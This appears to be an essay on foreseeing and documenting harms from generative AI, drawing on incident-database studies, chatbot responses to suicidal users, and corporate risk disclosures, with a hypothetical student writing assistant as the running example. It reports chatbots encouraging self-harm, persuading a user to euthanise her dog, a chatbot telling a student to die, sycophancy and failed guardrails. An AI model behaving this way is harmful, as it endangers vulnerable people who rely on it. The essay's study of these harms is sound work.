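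### What 499 incidents had in common

Checking predictions one at a time tends to miss harms that nobody predicted. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) started from the harms instead in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They searched two incident databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, for cases where generative AI was at fault, and found 499. Text systems accounted for 219 of these, and the rest involved images, video, audio or a combination.

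Two researchers coded each incident by hand. They recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure mode that contributed. They began with categories from earlier research and revised them as they read. The final scheme had 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in 4 categories.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
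| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failed common sense (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about the model's abilities and limits (3) |
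| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents. The most common harm was loss of autonomy, often through deepfakes that impersonated real people. Some harms required more than one failure. For example, a lawyer submitted invented cases to a court because the model hallucinated them and the lawyer did not check.

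One of the 41 harms, which the researchers called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. It occurs when generated material overwhelms a place intended for human work. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals.

Most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system. All but one of the autonomy harms fell on such people or organisations. Hallucination harmed users and developers more often than any other failure did.

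Two coding rules limit how far we can trust these results. If a report did not say whether anyone had actually been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was a mistake. Some of the recorded harms are therefore only concerns. If an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the most severe, judging severity partly by how many people a harm could affect. This could remove a harm to one user while keeping a harm to society, which would exaggerate the share of harms that fell on people other than users.

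### People who never open the product

A team that interviews only users will hear little about harms to anyone else. The magazine editors had not asked for generated stories, and the subject of a deepfake may never have used the program that made it. Users may have no reason to mention these harms, especially if they are causing them. Participants in Li and colleagues' 960-person survey were also often unaware of problems with how developers collect and use data.

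Li and colleagues' "contested use" category is especially relevant to the writing assistant. It covers cases where it is unclear whether someone used AI, including false accusations of dishonesty. A student who never opens the assistant could be accused of cheating because her classmates use it. Neither the product's usage records nor a survey of its users would include her, so the team would have to recruit students who avoid AI. The team could also talk to a teacher who runs a story competition and might soon have three hundred entries to read.

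The research should still focus heavily on users. Much of the harm to third parties came from fake images, audio and video, which the writing assistant cannot make. Hallucination was a common failure in text systems, and it often harms the person who relied on the text. Third parties may therefore suffer a smaller share of the harm from a writing assistant than from generative AI as a whole.

### Why another study found the opposite

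Li and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI. Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology, because a generative system gives its user something to direct at other people, such as a cloned voice. They also cite Hutiri and colleagues' study of speech generators, which found that most harms fell on people other than the user, although it drew on only 35 incidents.

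This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents automatically. Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand and counted people as interacting only if they did so directly and intentionally. A job applicant whose CV is rejected by a screening program might count as interacting with it under one definition but not the other. Researchers could measure the effect of the difference in definitions by coding both sets of incidents with the same ones.

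### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

Both databases Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Suppose a student relies on the writing assistant for two years and gradually loses the ability to plan an essay. The loss has no specific date, and no journalist will report it. The student may not notice it either, since her essays still get good marks.

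Li and colleagues point out that several harms of this kind, including psychological addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. The finding that most harm falls on people other than users could therefore partly reflect what the databases can record. Deepfakes may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand, while people have good reason to hide unauthorised use of AI at school or work.

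Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They asked in how many conversations each year a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people, and some of the others were safety tests or general warnings.

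The researchers then made their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how often its models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these rates to estimated US users of all chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
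| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds and their rate fell by almost half. Chatbots had probably become safer per conversation but far more widely used, though someone who looked only at the database might conclude that each conversation had become much more dangerous.

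The totals are very uncertain. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the rates may be too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. Not every bad response injures someone. In Mengesha and colleagues' model, the probability that use was rising while the rate of harm fell was only 59%. But even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 conversations with bad responses, compared with 12 database entries.

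Better categories alone will not solve this problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, using categories that include manipulation and dependency. About 86% of the incidents come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so a child's dependence on a chatbot usually has to be reported in the news before anyone can classify it. For harms that are too private or diffuse to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies. The writing assistant's team, for example, could have students plan an essay without the assistant every term and track the results.

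### Should designers speculate at all?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised speculative ethics in a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He objected to arguments that begin with "if this became possible" and then treat the consequences as if they already required a response. Such arguments make remote possibilities seem urgent and take up time that ethicists could have spent on existing problems. Klenk has a similar worry about generative AI, where ethical debate sometimes relies on speculative claims about future systems. The technology also changes so quickly that even a well-supported claim can soon be out of date.

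The literature on human-like chatbots gives this criticism some support. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports arguments that human-like design leads to over-reliance, delayed help-seeking and emotional dependency. Much of this work describes how harm could occur but includes little measurement of whether it does.

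However, the more successful predictions from 2021 built on what was already happening. People already talked to customer service bots and voice assistants, and experiments had shown that they found human-like chatbots more credible. Weidinger and colleagues only had to assume that chatbots would become more fluent. The writing assistant's team could similarly ask whether each step in an imagined harm already happens somewhere. Students confiding in the assistant would easily pass this test. The test would not have helped anyone foresee something as new as the flood of magazine submissions, so the team should leave some time for stranger ideas.

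Another criticism is that foresight makes little difference because companies foresee harm and release their products anyway. Public Citizen says technology businesses are "fully aware" of how human-like systems can influence consumers. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before its April 2025 update but had no release test for it. If this is the usual problem, better design fiction will not help much, and giving someone on the team the power to stop a release would help more.

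### Release as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that society can learn some effects of a new technology only by using it, so introducing it is a kind of experiment and should meet ethical standards like those for research. These should include starting small, monitoring the effects, being able to stop, informing those involved and giving vulnerable people extra protection. Klenk cites Mollen (2025) on the ethical issues raised by how we now "experiment" with generative AI in real-world use.

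This view fits the evidence on slow harms, which no prototype session could have shown. But a company could also use it to excuse any careless release by calling it an experiment. Microsoft's chatbots show the difference monitoring makes. The company stopped Tay within a day, strengthened its defences and then released Zo, whose team watched conversations in near real time. The team compiled a list of more than 100,000 trigger words and phrases, and some members joined troll forums to learn what people were planning. Replika had few guardrails, which drew little notice until a regulator intervened.

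Consent is the hardest condition to meet. In medical research, the people put at risk can usually refuse, but most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had never chosen to use the system. If the writing assistant's team runs a trial in two classrooms, it can ask the students and their parents for permission, but not the town councillor whom the assistant might misquote. The team can still limit the risk to the councillor, for example by keeping quotations out of the first trial.

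### Not foreseen, or foreseen and ignored?

The remedy for a harm depends on whether the company failed to foresee it or foresaw it and did nothing. Investor filings offer some evidence of which happened, since US-listed companies must disclose significant risks in them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. In 45% of the incidents, a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. For example, Alphabet had done so before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In half of the incidents, no company involved disclosed the type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

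Disclosure also changed little after an incident. For 845 incidents, filings mentioned the type of risk both before and after the incident. The wording stayed the same in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it changed without adding anything about that risk.

A company's filing can show that it had identified a type of risk by a certain date, but a risk missing from the filing may still have been foreseen. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and a teenager's dependence on a chatbot may cost the company nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap left the risk of over-reliance on their chatbots largely undisclosed, although researchers had been writing about it for years. A general warning is also weak evidence that a company foresaw a specific harm. The study left out companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which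 had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. Suppose the writing assistant encourages a student who has stopped eating to keep fasting. An investigator would want the team's dated harm lists, its test results, the complaints it received, and a record of who read them. If the team listed the danger but never built or tested a safeguard, it foresaw the harm and failed to act. If it built a safeguard that passed reasonable tests but later failed, the tests need improving.

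If the documents never mention the danger, the investigator still has to decide whether the team should have thought of it. Reviewers who already know the outcome would be poor judges of this, so one way is to give several independent teams the original product description, without telling them what happened, and ask them to list possible harms. If most of them mention eating disorders, the company probably overlooked something it could have foreseen.

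When a team prevents a harm it foresaw, no incident occurs, so the concern can look like a false alarm. For severe harms, the team could run the same simulated conversations with the safeguard on and off, which would show what the safeguard prevents without putting users at risk.

Outsiders rarely see this material. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Lawsuits make some internal documents public, mostly after someone has suffered serious harm. Before releasing the writing assistant, the company could give an independent body a dated copy of its harm list, with permission to open it if a student is hurt.
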